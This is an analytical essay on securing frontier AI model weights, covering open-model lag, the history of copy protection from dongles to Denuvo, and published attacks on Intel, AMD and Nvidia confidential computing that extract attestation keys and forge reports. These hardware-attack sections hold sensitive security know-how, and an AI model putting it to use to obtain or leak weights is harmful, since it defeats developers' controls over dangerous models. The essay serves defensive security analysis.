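Opponents of restriction also argue that open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Another interviewee, Papadatos, called this overstated and said developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. Papadatos gave the example of a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

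Delangue's argument works best for organisations with skilled staff, who can put a new model to use as quickly as an attacker can. Hugging Face is about as well prepared as any organisation could be, so its experience is weak evidence of how hospitals would fare.

### What a few months are worth

A copy limit prevents misuse only until someone can get an equally capable model elsewhere. If open models are seven months behind, preventing leaks for ten years gives no more protection against misuse than preventing them for seven months. (The developer's commercial interest may last longer, since customers might still prefer its model.)

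A seven-month lead can still justify a good deal of security. In the earlier example, 100 holders each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year. The chance of at least one leak within seven months would be about 44 per cent. If hardware binding cut each holder's risk to 0.1 per cent a year, that chance would fall to about 6 per cent, and the developer would be much more likely to keep its whole lead.

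The lead may also be longer than the published lags, because researchers measure those lags from a closed model's release, and the weights exist before then. A thief who took the weights during testing would have the model before the public did, and long before an open equivalent appeared.

AISI warns that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI reported one such attack in October 2026, in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost about $1,000 per release.

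If the best closed models could do the same thing six months earlier, Firefox's developers had six months to speed up their delivery of fixes before anyone could download a model with this ability. Meanwhile, the closed models' providers could refuse requests and suspend accounts, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. A lag is therefore valuable for problems that defenders can fix in a few months, such as a slow update process, but much less so where the defence takes years, such as replacing old hospital equipment.

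### Where restricted users go

Gomes focuses on users rather than rival developers, arguing that restrictions push people towards unapproved tools. Gomes also expects some people to rely more on foreign cloud companies and others to choose providers outside Western regulation. On this view, governments would see less of how people use AI without making that use much safer.

Besides chip smuggling, Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employers had prohibited. Gomes also notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that ordinary computers can run many of them with free software.

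None of this evidence directly measures what happens when a government or developer restricts weights. The Gartner survey shows that bans at work are hard to enforce, but when an employee secretly uses a commercial chatbot, its provider can still monitor that use. The growth of Hugging Face shows how popular open models are when people are free to publish them, but not that restrictions on other models drove users there.

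The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation contains better evidence for Gomes's argument, although it makes a different point. American companies restrict access to their models by region, and the advisory describes a grey market of intermediaries that bypasses those restrictions and makes users harder to trace. This is close to what Gomes predicts. However, the companies described in the advisory wanted large amounts of training data and would probably have hidden their identities even without regional restrictions.

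A restriction can also displace some users and still reduce total risk. Suppose that unsupervised use is three times as risky as supervised use, and that all users are equally risky. A restriction then raises total risk only if more than a third of the people who lose access move to unsupervised channels. The people most determined to misuse a model are probably the most likely to move, which would lower that threshold, but they may have to settle for a less capable model.

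Gomes objects to restrictions that leave people with no supervised alternative, but accepts that subsidised, monitored cloud services would keep more users within reach of auditors. A developer that kept its weights closed but sold affordable access, or installed protected copies on customers' premises, would avoid much of this objection.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Nobody has published a good estimate of how far behind open models would be without distillation. A laboratory could get one by training two student models that differ only in whether they learned from a teacher model's answers, then testing both on private tasks unlike anything the teacher had been asked. If the distilled student also did much better on those tasks, distillation would have transferred general ability. If it did better only on familiar kinds of question, closed weights would protect more than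 the public benchmarks suggest.

American companies can run a rougher test by following the agencies' advice. If they block most distillation and open models then fall further behind on private benchmarks, control over access to closed models affects who can build capable ones. If the lag stays at six or seven months, Chinese developers are probably making most of their progress independently. Researchers would have to allow for other changes in the same period, including the US restrictions on remote access to advanced chips that took effect in November 2026.

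Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were under export controls from 12 to 30 June 2026. Researchers could study displacement by using usage records to count how many foreign customers switched to Chinese or locally run models during those 18 days, and how many came back. This would reveal quick changes of supplier, but the period was too short to show whether a company would rebuild its products around a different model.

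The most direct way to judge whether a closed model's weights are worth guarding would be to compare the model with the best open model available on the same day, using private tests of the abilities that governments worry about most. If the open model could do nearly everything the closed one could, a thief would gain little from the closed model's weights, and protecting them would do little to control capability. The weights would be worth guarding for as long as the closed model could do important things that no open model could.

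## What happened to copy protection on films, games and television

A developer must keep its weights secure for at least seven months to preserve a seven-month lead over open models. Software companies, film studios and broadcasters have tried to stop people from copying their products since the 1970s. Some of their systems failed within hours of a product's release, while others held for years.

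### Dongles and licence servers

The first personal computers had no serial numbers, so a program could not tell one machine from another. Some software companies therefore supplied a dongle, a small device that the customer plugged in and the program checked for. Ross Anderson explains in the textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020) that the simplest dongles held only a serial number. Most could answer a challenge from the program, much as a processor does in attestation, and a few expensive ones carried out an essential part of the program's work.

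If a program only checked for the dongle, a hobbyist could remove the check, and many people competed to publish unprotected versions soon after a launch. Paying customers often used these versions too, because they were easier to back up and often more reliable. The expensive dongles were much harder to defeat because they did some of the program's calculations, which a copy would still lack after the check was removed.

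Most companies eventually stopped using dongles to protect cheap software, because dongles interfered with one another and people who casually copied a program would often have gone without it rather than pay. Makers of expensive specialist programs, such as those used to design chips and ships, moved to licence servers, which appeared in 1988. A licence server is a machine on the customer's network that acts as a shared dongle. If a company has paid for 20 computers, the server lets 20 run the program at once. A copy limit on weights would work in a similar way.

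A skilled person could still remove the check from the program. According to Anderson, this became harder as programs grew, and large companies lost interest in doing it after software makers sued a few of them. Microsoft's regular security fixes, which began in 2003, gave customers another reason to stay licensed. A hospital that runs a licensed model would have similar reasons to keep to its contract, but stolen weights keep working without updates.

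Online registration also helped Microsoft detect large-scale piracy. The company found that a third of the copies of Office sold in Germany were counterfeit, and traced them to a small factory near Cambridge, where most of the staff believed they were working for a genuine Microsoft supplier. Supporters of provenance ledgers hope for this kind of success, but it depended on customers registering their copies, and someone who stole model weights would not register them.

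### DVD and Blu-ray discs

Electronics companies introduced the DVD in 1996. Hollywood would not release its best films on the discs without copy protection, so engineers added an encryption system, CSS, at the last minute. US export rules limited its keys to 40 bits, or about a trillion possibilities, and poor design reduced the effective strength to only 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities.

CSS, the encryption on DVDs, was first broken in 1999, partly because of a weakness in one company's software player, according to Seltzer's *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good* (2010). Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Industry lawyers won injunctions against people who posted it, but this only drew attention to the program, which supporters printed on T-shirts and put into songs. Norway prosecuted Johansen, who was finally cleared in 2003.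 The studios could not replace CSS without making existing players useless, so they kept selling discs with broken protection, and by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from them.

Intel paid Anderson's team at Cambridge to spend a fortnight trying to break a prototype software player. They got about halfway, and Intel then told customers that Cambridge could not break it. Johansen later succeeded after about a month's work. If the maker of a secure weight module reports that expert testers failed to break it, attackers may still succeed, because they may have more time than the testers did.

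The designers of Blu-ray and its rival, HD-DVD, expected attackers to break the discs' copy protection system, AACS, and planned for recovery. If someone published the keys from one player, the studios could make new discs that those keys would not open. AACS also included a way to trace leaked keys to the player they came from, as CITP Blog's *AACS* describes. CITP Blog's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) points out that the value of this blacklisting depends on how long each leaked key remains usable.

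The first attackers could open only one film at a time. In February 2007 a hacker called Arnezami published a key that opened every disc on the market. CITP Blog attributed the key's reach to a quirk in how the AACS authority had chosen its keys. The authority could have blacklisted the affected players immediately, but their owners could not then have played new discs. It decided to have the player software reissued first, according to CITP Blog's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007). Corel, which made one of the players, warned customers that they would lose the ability to play high-definition discs unless they installed the free update (Fox News, 2015). The authority announced the reissue in early April, and attackers had broken the updated system by 18 May.

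Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* (2007) noted that new keys could protect only future films. Anyone with the old key could still decrypt every disc already in a shop or a home.

The authority also tried to remove the leaked key from the internet. The key was a 128-bit number, short enough to paste into a comment. Freedom to Tinker recounts how Digg, a news-sharing site, sided with its users and posted the number itself.

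A developer who lets encrypted weights circulate freely would face a similar risk. Once thousands of people have the encrypted file, anyone who extracts its key from an approved machine can release the model by posting one line of text. The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting each customer's copy with a different key and restricting downloads, but this sacrifices some of the convenience that made hardware binding attractive.

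A separate system, HDCP, protects video on its way from a player to a screen. Seltzer explains that it encrypts the signal and checks that the equipment at the other end of the cable is trustworthy. Each device has its own keys, so the licensing company can blacklist a compromised device, but all the keys derive from one master key. In September 2010 someone anonymously published the master key, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed it was genuine. Anyone with the master key can create valid keys for a new device, so blacklisting old devices no longer helps. A later version of HDCP uses a different design, but it needs new equipment at both ends of the cable.

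### Pay-television cards

Pay-television companies did better, although pirates broke their systems many times. By the late 1980s a typical subscriber had a set-top box, which unscrambled the picture, and a smartcard, which supplied the box with a new key about every half-second. Broadcasters kept the secrets in the cheap card so that they could recover from a break without replacing the expensive box.

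In the mid-1990s pirates were copying each new pay-TV card within months. By the middle of 1995 Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5 per cent of its revenue to pirate cards. Most came by mail order from Dublin, because selling them was not yet illegal in Ireland. A replacement card cost several dollars, and most subscribers paid less than $20 a month, so broadcasters did not want to issue new cards more than once a year.

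Between card issues, broadcasters fought the pirates over the air. They bought pirate cards, looked for small differences from the genuine ones, and transmitted instructions that only genuine cards would carry out correctly. Anderson explains that broadcasters gained by waiting until a pirate had many customers. Switching off all their cards at once destroyed the pirate's reputation, and by then the pirate had often driven smaller competitors out of business.

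Eurocrypt, one of these systems, could also exclude a single card efficiently. Each card held its own key and a series of group keys, the first shared with one other card, the next with three others, the next with seven, and so on. To exclude a card, the broadcaster sent a new master key encrypted for the half of subscribers that did not include it, then for the next quarter, then for the next eighth, and so on. Excluding one card among ten million takes 24 steps, because 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. Each step takes about two messages, since the broadcaster also has to replace a group key that the excluded card knows.

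The total is fewer than 50 messages. At about ten messages a second, the broadcaster could finish in five seconds, whereas sending a separate message to every subscriber would take more than 11 days. But the broadcaster first had to find out whose key the pirates were using.

Broadcasters later put their own secret encryption methods into the card's circuits, which left only a handful of laboratories able to copy a card. The broadcasters hired many of those laboratories as consultants and watched the rest. They also pursued the main pirates. One of them, Chris Cary, had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to work out the design of Sky's card. Sky's security consultants placed a spy in Cary's Dublin sales office, and Sky brought a private prosecution against him. When Cary fled an open prison, Sky's detectives tracked him to New Zealand.

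Pirates kept cloning pay-television cards after broadcasters moved to digital television. Pay-television still grew until 2008, when 75 per cent of US households subscribed, and online video, rather than piracy, displaced it.

### Consoles and computer games

Console makers often sell their machines cheaply and make their money on games, so they have a strong reason to control what the machines run. Most consoles accept only software that the manufacturer has signed. Anderson mentions Bunnie Huang, who overcame the protection on Microsoft's first Xbox as a student at MIT, within months of its launch in 2001. Sony's PlayStation 3 resisted pirated games for nearly four years. At the end of 2010, hackers showed that a mistake in how Sony signed its software had exposed the private signing key. Sony sued some of them, but it could not easily change the key, because the consoles it had already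 sold had to keep running existing games.

Games for ordinary computers are harder to protect, because the player controls the whole machine. Many publishers use Denuvo, which hides parts of a game's code and checks the computer it is running on. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how long successive versions lasted. Crackers, the people who remove protection from games, took about a month to defeat the first version in 2014. The next version lasted about a year and a half, but by 2017 crackers were releasing cracked copies of some games on launch day. Later versions slowed them down again. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two people were still working on cracking Denuvo, and most of the games it protected remained uncracked.

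In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a bypass that runs beneath Windows. It leaves Denuvo in place and gives false answers to its checks. Players have to turn off important security features to use it, which puts their computers at serious risk, but many were evidently willing to do so. Within months, a pirated version of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared an hour after the game's release. Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, said it was already working on stronger versions, according to The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken*.

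In September 2026 Denuvo also sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 over 26 games (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). DenuvOwO, a group that distributed bypasses, then announced that it was stopping (Sobiraj, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, 2026), but voices38 carried on. Denuvo won permission to demand records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs the games shop Steam. The records did not identify voices38, who had released another crack only days before (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*).

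Publishers may still have good reason to pay for Denuvo, because games make most of their money soon after release. William Volckmann studied 86 protected games released on Steam between 2014 and 2022. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its first week earned about 20 per cent less than it would have with the protection intact. A crack after six weeks reduced revenue by about 5 per cent, and one after 12 weeks had almost no effect. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after 12 weeks with minimal losses, according to heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*.

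The estimate is more convincing than a simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games. TechSpot explains that price, genre and popularity did not predict how quickly games were cracked, so Volckmann could treat the timing as largely random. But his data end before the 2025 bypass, and publishers today cannot count on 12 weeks of protection.

A developer with a seven-month lead needs protection that lasts about 30 weeks. The second version of Denuvo lasted that long, but the first version and those of early 2026 did not. Buyers could not have known at launch whether their version would last long enough.

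### What the longer-lived systems had in common

AACS and pay-television could both replace their keys, but pay-television could do it much faster. A broadcaster could change keys over the air in seconds, and everything it transmitted afterwards would use the new ones. The AACS authority had to wait for studios to press new discs and for customers to update their players. Hardware binding could work as quickly as pay-television, because a key server can immediately deny keys to a compromised machine.

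Besides speed, broadcasters had the advantage of selling something new every day, so a pirate with last month's keys could not watch tonight's football match. A developer sells the same weights for months, so refusing a new key to a machine that has already leaked them does not protect that model.

Limiting the number of devices can also help, but the film industry has not always limited it enough. In 2005 the organisers of the Academy Awards sent special DVD players to about 6,000 people who had to watch films before their general release on disc. Seltzer reports that the players annoyed their users and that copies leaked anyway. This roughly fits the earlier calculation for holders of weights. If each of 6,000 people had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 99 per cent.

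Many films also leaked before anyone had added copy protection. Seltzer cites a 2003 study by Byers and colleagues that attributed more than three-quarters of leaks to insiders, who often leaked the film before the DVD came out. Copy protection on a disc could not have prevented those early leaks. Similarly, hardware binding does not protect the readable copies of model weights on a developer's training systems.

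Legal pressure worked best on people and companies with something to lose. Software makers could sue a large company over unlicensed copies, and Sky could get a commercial pirate imprisoned. Lawsuits and prosecutions worked much less well against a teenager in Norway or an anonymous cracker. IBM decided in 1969 to rely on the law instead of technical protection, which it thought would burden customers without stopping clever thieves. An AI developer could not expect a lawsuit to deter a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights.

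It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, because companies changed their prices and products at the same time. In 1983, for example, Borland began selling its Turbo Pascal programming tool for $49.95, when competing products cost about $500. Anderson borrowed a copy from a friend, liked it and bought one. Lower prices and convenient legal services probably reduced piracy in ways that stronger locks did not. A cheap interface might similarly discourage some people from looking for leaked weights, but not those who want to use a model in ways its developer forbids.

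### Software that customers never receive

The most durable answer to software piracy was to stop giving customers the software and sell it as an online service instead. In 2008 Anderson suggested that this might be "the ultimate copyright protection", because a customer cannot buy the program, keep an old version or use it offline. By 2020 the industry had largely moved to this model. Anderson concluded that "the issue of copy protection goes away" when companies run some or all of a program's functions on their own servers and sell it by subscription.

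In online games, much of the game's logic runs on the company's server, so the company can give away the program that players install. A copy is of little use without an account, and the company's main worry becomes cheating. The server does part of the program's work, as the expensive dongles of the 1980s did, but the customer has no device to take apart.

An interface to a model gives even stronger protection because the whole model runs on the developer's servers. A customer who breaks every protection on their own computer still does not have the model. The developer can also change the model without asking anyone to install an update.

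Streaming has done less to prevent copying of films, because the service has to send the viewer the entire film. Netflix and others encrypt their video and rely on protection built into browsers, such as Google's Widevine. Apple has repeatedly updated its own system, FairPlay, after people released programs that removed it. Copies of popular series still reach pirate sites, often within hours. Streaming companies prosper mainly because subscriptions are convenient.

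A model behind an interface is therefore more like an online program than a streamed film. Distillation is the closest equivalent to recording the screen, but it takes much more work because the distiller has to train a different model. That model may be less capable than the original, whereas a screen recording is a nearly perfect copy of the film.

Anderson was writing about customers. A company that runs its product as an online service no longer has to control millions of customers' computers, but it still has to protect a limited number of data centres from thieves, which is a more ordinary task. That is a big improvement, but a break-in could be worse for an AI developer than for most online businesses. A model's weights are almost the whole product, whereas a shopping site also depends on customers, suppliers and staff that a thief does not get by stealing its code.

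Some customers also cannot use an online service. A hospital may refuse to send its records elsewhere, for example, or a military site may have no internet connection. A developer that sends weights to these customers faces the old problem of copy protection again, and hardware binding is most useful in these cases.

### Films and frontier weights compared

The more closely model weights resemble a film, the more this history applies to them. The last column of the table gives a judgement on each point.

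| | Film | Frontier weights | The DRM record as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | Thousands to millions of buyers | A few sites for a closed model, many more if customers receive copies | Worse for a closed model, because it overstates the risk |
| File size | About 4 gigabytes on a DVD, up to 50 on a Blu-ray disc | About a terabyte for a trillion one-byte weights | Better, because size protected earlier products only briefly |
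| Equipment needed to use a copy | Almost any computer | Servers with a terabyte or more of fast memory | Worse, because far fewer people could use a leaked copy |
| Value to a state | Very little | Potentially very high | Worse, because it includes hardly any attackers with a state's resources |
| Ability to renew protection | New keys for later films, but not for discs already sold | New keys for later models, but not for one already stolen | Better, because the same limit applies |
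| Harm from the first leak | Lost sales | Permanent loss of control over the model | Worse, because it understates the harm |

The history of music copying appears to support the judgement on file size, even though a terabyte is 250 times as much as a DVD holds. Music companies once relied on size to limit copying. A CD holds about 650 megabytes, which was too much for most people to send over the internet in the early 1990s. The MP3 format then reduced a song to a few megabytes, and by 1998 MP3 files made up about 40 per cent of network traffic at MIT. Quantization similarly shrinks weights. At four bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, which a link carrying one gigabit a second can move in a little over an hour. In 2001, according to Anderson, sending a single DVD over home broadband took hours.

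The differences in holders and equipment favour the developer, although the first of these advantages shrinks with each customer who receives a copy.

The other differences favour the attacker. Cary's $105,000 was enough to copy a television card that protected a large business. RAND puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, more than 700 times as much, and a state might value a frontier model at more than it cost to train. Protection that deterred pirates in the 1990s could therefore be far too weak for model weights.

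Media companies could also tolerate a level of copying that would be unacceptable for a dangerous model. Sky lost 5 per cent of its revenue to pirates and stayed in business, and Disney made a fortune from discs that anyone could copy. These companies only needed most people to keep paying, whereas a single leak could put a dangerous model in a hostile state's hands.

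## How well trusted hardware has resisted attack

Hardware binding needs a chip that can keep a key secret from the person who has the machine. Since September 2025, researchers have extracted secrets from protected Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000, and in one case with software alone. Pirates had earlier extracted secrets from television cards and games consoles, but those were cheap consumer products with much weaker protection than modern server processors.

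### How a server protects a running model

A server that runs a large model has a main processor and several graphics processors (GPUs). The main processor encrypts whatever a protected program keeps in memory and holds the encryption key inside the chip. Intel's SGX protects single programs this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine.

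Nvidia's GPUs have their own protected mode, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that this mode works only if the main processor is also protected. A developer therefore checks two signed reports, one from each chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on servers with Intel's TDX, the GPU releases the keys for the protected session only after these checks succeed.

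The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. *CloakLM* explains that decrypting them at every access would be too slow, so the hardware controls which software may read them. In data-centre GPUs, this memory is in the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to reach than memory modules in sockets.

A model too large for one GPU also depends on the links between GPUs, and attestation doesn't yet cover these fully. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer who shares a server containing Nvidia's Blackwell B300 GPUs cannot use attestation to check the software that manages the links or the tables that direct traffic across them, and so has to trust the server's operator for both.

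### Four attacks on servers

Two groups of researchers published attacks on main memory in the autumn of 2025. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes WireTap, an attack by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. Chuang, Seto and colleagues then extended WireTap to newer servers in *TEE.fail*. Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD processors that does not require opening the machine.

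| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory | Physical, for less than 45 minutes | Under $1,000 | A key for signing attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Data from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Physical, for about 15 minutes | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing keys on AMD |
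| Shen and Qin's attack | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | An administrator's control of the server | No special equipment | The root secret behind the processor's attestation keys |

The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. DDR5 is the type of memory that succeeded DDR4. The change from DDR4 to DDR5 matters because customers could have hoped to avoid WireTap and Battering RAM by buying newer servers. Both attacks worked only on DDR4, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

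All three memory attacks use a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. An earlier study put the cost of this set-up at about $170,000, and some companies that relied on protected hardware argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could attack it. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than a hundredth of that, and think a hobbyist could do the same.

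A weakness in the encryption made this possible. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted versions are identical, so an observer without the key can tell that a value has recurred. Over time, such patterns can reveal a secret. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers did not have this flaw, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the method when it extended protection to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much.

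### Why a stolen signing key is worse than one opened machine

An attacker who opens a server and reads its memory gets whatever that server held. A stolen attestation key can do more damage, because the attacker can use it to obtain models that the server never held.

Suppose a developer sends model keys to any customer whose processor produces a valid attestation report. A dishonest customer with a stolen attestation key can sign a report describing approved software on protected hardware, although neither is in use. Because the signature is genuine, the developer's key server cannot distinguish this report from one produced by real protected hardware, and it releases the model's key to an ordinary computer. The customer can decrypt and copy the weights, then do the same with the next model.

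Chuang and colleagues took their key from an Intel machine with every current security update. According to the Ethereum forum post, they used it to sign a report containing nonsensical values, and the standard check still gave the report Intel's highest trust rating.

The researchers also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They passed the check for Nvidia's confidential computing while running their programs, including an interface for a language model, without protection. The published account doesn't describe anyone extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. Forging the main processor's report was enough, because the GPU's protection relies on that report.

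The tests used Phala Network's dstack toolkit and did not involve the weights of a closed model, so they are not evidence that anyone could have taken weights from Microsoft's or Amazon's services. But any system that accepts an Intel report as sufficient proof has the same weakness.

Repairing attestation would not prevent attacks that steal keys without forging a report. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system in which every participating computer relies on one shared master key. They extracted a private key directly from one computer's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key. A developer who encrypts every customer's weights with the same key would take a similar risk.

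*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the manufacturer's certificate ties an attestation key to the identifier of the chip it came from. If the developer sends model keys only to chips on an approved list, an attestation key extracted from a server the thief bought elsewhere is useless. The thief then needs access to a machine on the list, which the licensed customer already has.

### AMD's root secret

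AMD keeps its attestation keys out of main memory, so the TEE.fail researchers did not obtain them by watching memory traffic. Shen and Qin reached the secret behind those keys through software.

AMD stores a different root secret in each processor's fuses, tiny components meant to keep their setting permanently. The chip hashes this secret repeatedly to produce a signing key for each version of its firmware (built-in software). In simplified form, version 10 receives the secret after 245 hashes and version 9 after 246. Hashing version 10's value once more gives version 9's, but version 10's value cannot be worked out from version 9's. If attackers break version 9, AMD can therefore release version 10, and developers can insist on reports signed with the newer key.

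Shen and Qin got around this by recovering the root secret. They took control of old firmware through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, then exploited weak protection of the fuses. Anyone with the root secret can calculate the key for every version and forge a report that appears to come from a fully up-to-date processor.

This attack is harder for AMD to dismiss than a physical one, because Shen and Qin assumed an attacker who controls the server's software and can change its stored firmware, which SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. AMD replied in April 2026 that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw that was already public. But AMD introduced the version keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not undermine new firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that it still could. The 2021 flaw is in start-up code that AMD cannot change after manufacture.

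The result applies to Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, and may not apply to later ones. A developer could refuse to send keys to Milan processors, but customers who own them would then have to buy new hardware.

By 2021, other researchers had already extracted similar secrets from several generations of AMD processors, including Milan, by interfering with the chip's power supply. Shen and Qin cite this attack, which normally requires someone to open the server. Five years later, a different flaw made the same kind of theft possible through software. A developer who dismisses a physical attack as impractical should therefore allow for an easier one appearing during the hardware's working life.

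Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) acknowledge in *AMD SEV-SNP* that confidential computing replaces trust in many parties with trust in one, the manufacturer. A cloud customer no longer has to trust every administrator, but a mistake by AMD can affect everyone who uses the same generation of chip.

### Locks inside the model

Some researchers have tried to lock the model itself, so that it gives correct answers only on a device that holds a secret key. One such design, HPNN, was published in 2020. Oesch and colleagues report that four years later, another team recovered information about its key without reading the key from the device. The team used the locked model's structure and weights, together with answers that included scores. Storing a key safely is therefore not enough if the locked model contains clues to it.

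The attack requires answers from a working copy, and a device that returned answers without scores might resist it better. The attack is also weak evidence about the security of weights encrypted by a standard method. A thief can examine the weights of a model like HPNN in detail, but an encrypted file is meant to look random to anyone without the key. This is a reason to prefer ordinary encryption to a lock trained into the model.

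Drones, medical sensors and other small devices are particularly vulnerable because a thief can carry one away. Oesch and colleagues note that even if a stolen model will not run elsewhere, the thief can keep querying it on the stolen device, or may be able to recover usable weights. An attacker can also infer secrets from a chip's power use and radio emissions. One defence splits each sensitive value into random parts, so that a single measurement reveals little. In one set of designs for neural networks, this defence increased a combined measure of chip area and delay about fivefold.

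Other protected chips have failed too. Oesch and colleagues cite attacks that used a processor's own power controls to break Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone, which many phones use. Another attack, Starbleed, defeated the encryption on a family of programmable chips from Xilinx. These attacks exploited flaws in particular products, some of them now old, and don't prove that every chip will fail. But they fit the conclusion of *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers on running AI on phones and other devices. It found that isolation makes attacks harder, but that numerous studies have shown ways around it.

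### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD do not claim to stop these physical attacks. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), published the day the research came out, repeated that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix because the attacks are out of scope. AMD had already excluded physical attacks in its original description of SEV-SNP.

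Asad and colleagues explain that a cloud company usually both runs the server's software and looks after the building. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against attacks the company might make through the software, but it relies on the company to keep the building secure. They argue that TEE.fail and Battering RAM confirm that manufacturers were right to leave physical attacks out of the design. That is reasonable if someone trustworthy guards the server, so the strength of the argument depends on where the server is.

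The Ethereum forum post describes armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical security at Google's data centres. An outsider would struggle to get near a server, let alone install a circuit board in one. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. According to the forum post, an attack of this kind would be hard to hide because several people would probably know about it. Both could be right, since an attack that leaves no trace on the server might still be recorded on camera.

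The manufacturers' reply is therefore fairly convincing when the attacker is an ordinary criminal. It is weaker when the attacker is an insider, who may need only 15 minutes with the machine, or a government that can order the data centre to cooperate. The post notes that in 2023 US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are secret demands for records. That number is a poor measure of the risk to weights, because demanding records is very different from ordering a company to open a server. The letters do show, however, that a company may have to cooperate with a government without telling its customers.

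Dionna Glaze worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025. In remarks quoted in the post, Glaze said that removing the host from the trust boundary was a bad aim, and that the technology's real purpose was to make forced disclosure of customers' data "technically too expensive". A developer could accept that standard for a data centre run by a company with a reputation to protect.

The manufacturers' reply gives a developer very little reassurance when a model runs on a customer's own premises. A hospital that runs a closed model on its own server, for example, controls the building, the staff and the machine. The manufacturers assume that whoever hosts the hardware won't attack it physically, but a copy limit is meant to work even if the host wants to copy the model.

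Most hospitals would never try to steal the weights. The protection would still stop an employee from copying the file to a memory stick, and it would stop an intruder who gained ordinary access to the server over the network. But a customer that did set out to steal the weights could easily afford the equipment and could work for weeks without a guard interrupting. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch between protection and threat in blockchain systems, which had adopted protected hardware so that users would not have to trust the operators of individual machines.

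### Proving where a machine is

A guarded data centre helps only if the developer knows the server is inside it. Ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the software but not the location. According to the forum post, a TDX report from Google's cloud carried no signature from Google to show that it came from a Google building. The author could start Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and produce a report that looked the same.

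Sakurai's proposed remedy, TEE Anchor, adds a signature from the organisation that looks after the machine. When a data centre installs a server, it reads the processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. A developer runs the usual attestation check, then confirms that the identifier in the report matches one the data centre has signed. A report forged with a key from somebody else's processor would fail because the data centre would not have signed that processor's identifier. If the data centre sells the server or suspects tampering, it can withdraw the certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

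Sakurai tested TEE Anchor, a working prototype, with attestation data from Intel and AMD hardware, and used an emulator for Arm because no production Arm hardware was available. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel systems, so the delay is unlikely to prevent its use.

The alternatives each have a narrower reach or require more work. AMD has a signing key for registered cloud companies, but other organisations apparently cannot use it. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is open to any owner but covers only Intel processors. Intel now distributes it with its attestation software, although the data format was still a draft in July 2026, when Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney published a revision, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (2026). A group called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm where a machine is, which is slow because they have to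 check each processor.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had controls besides attestation on who could join or added them. The paper's author works at Ritual, which uses the same hardware, and so had a commercial reason to play down the problem.

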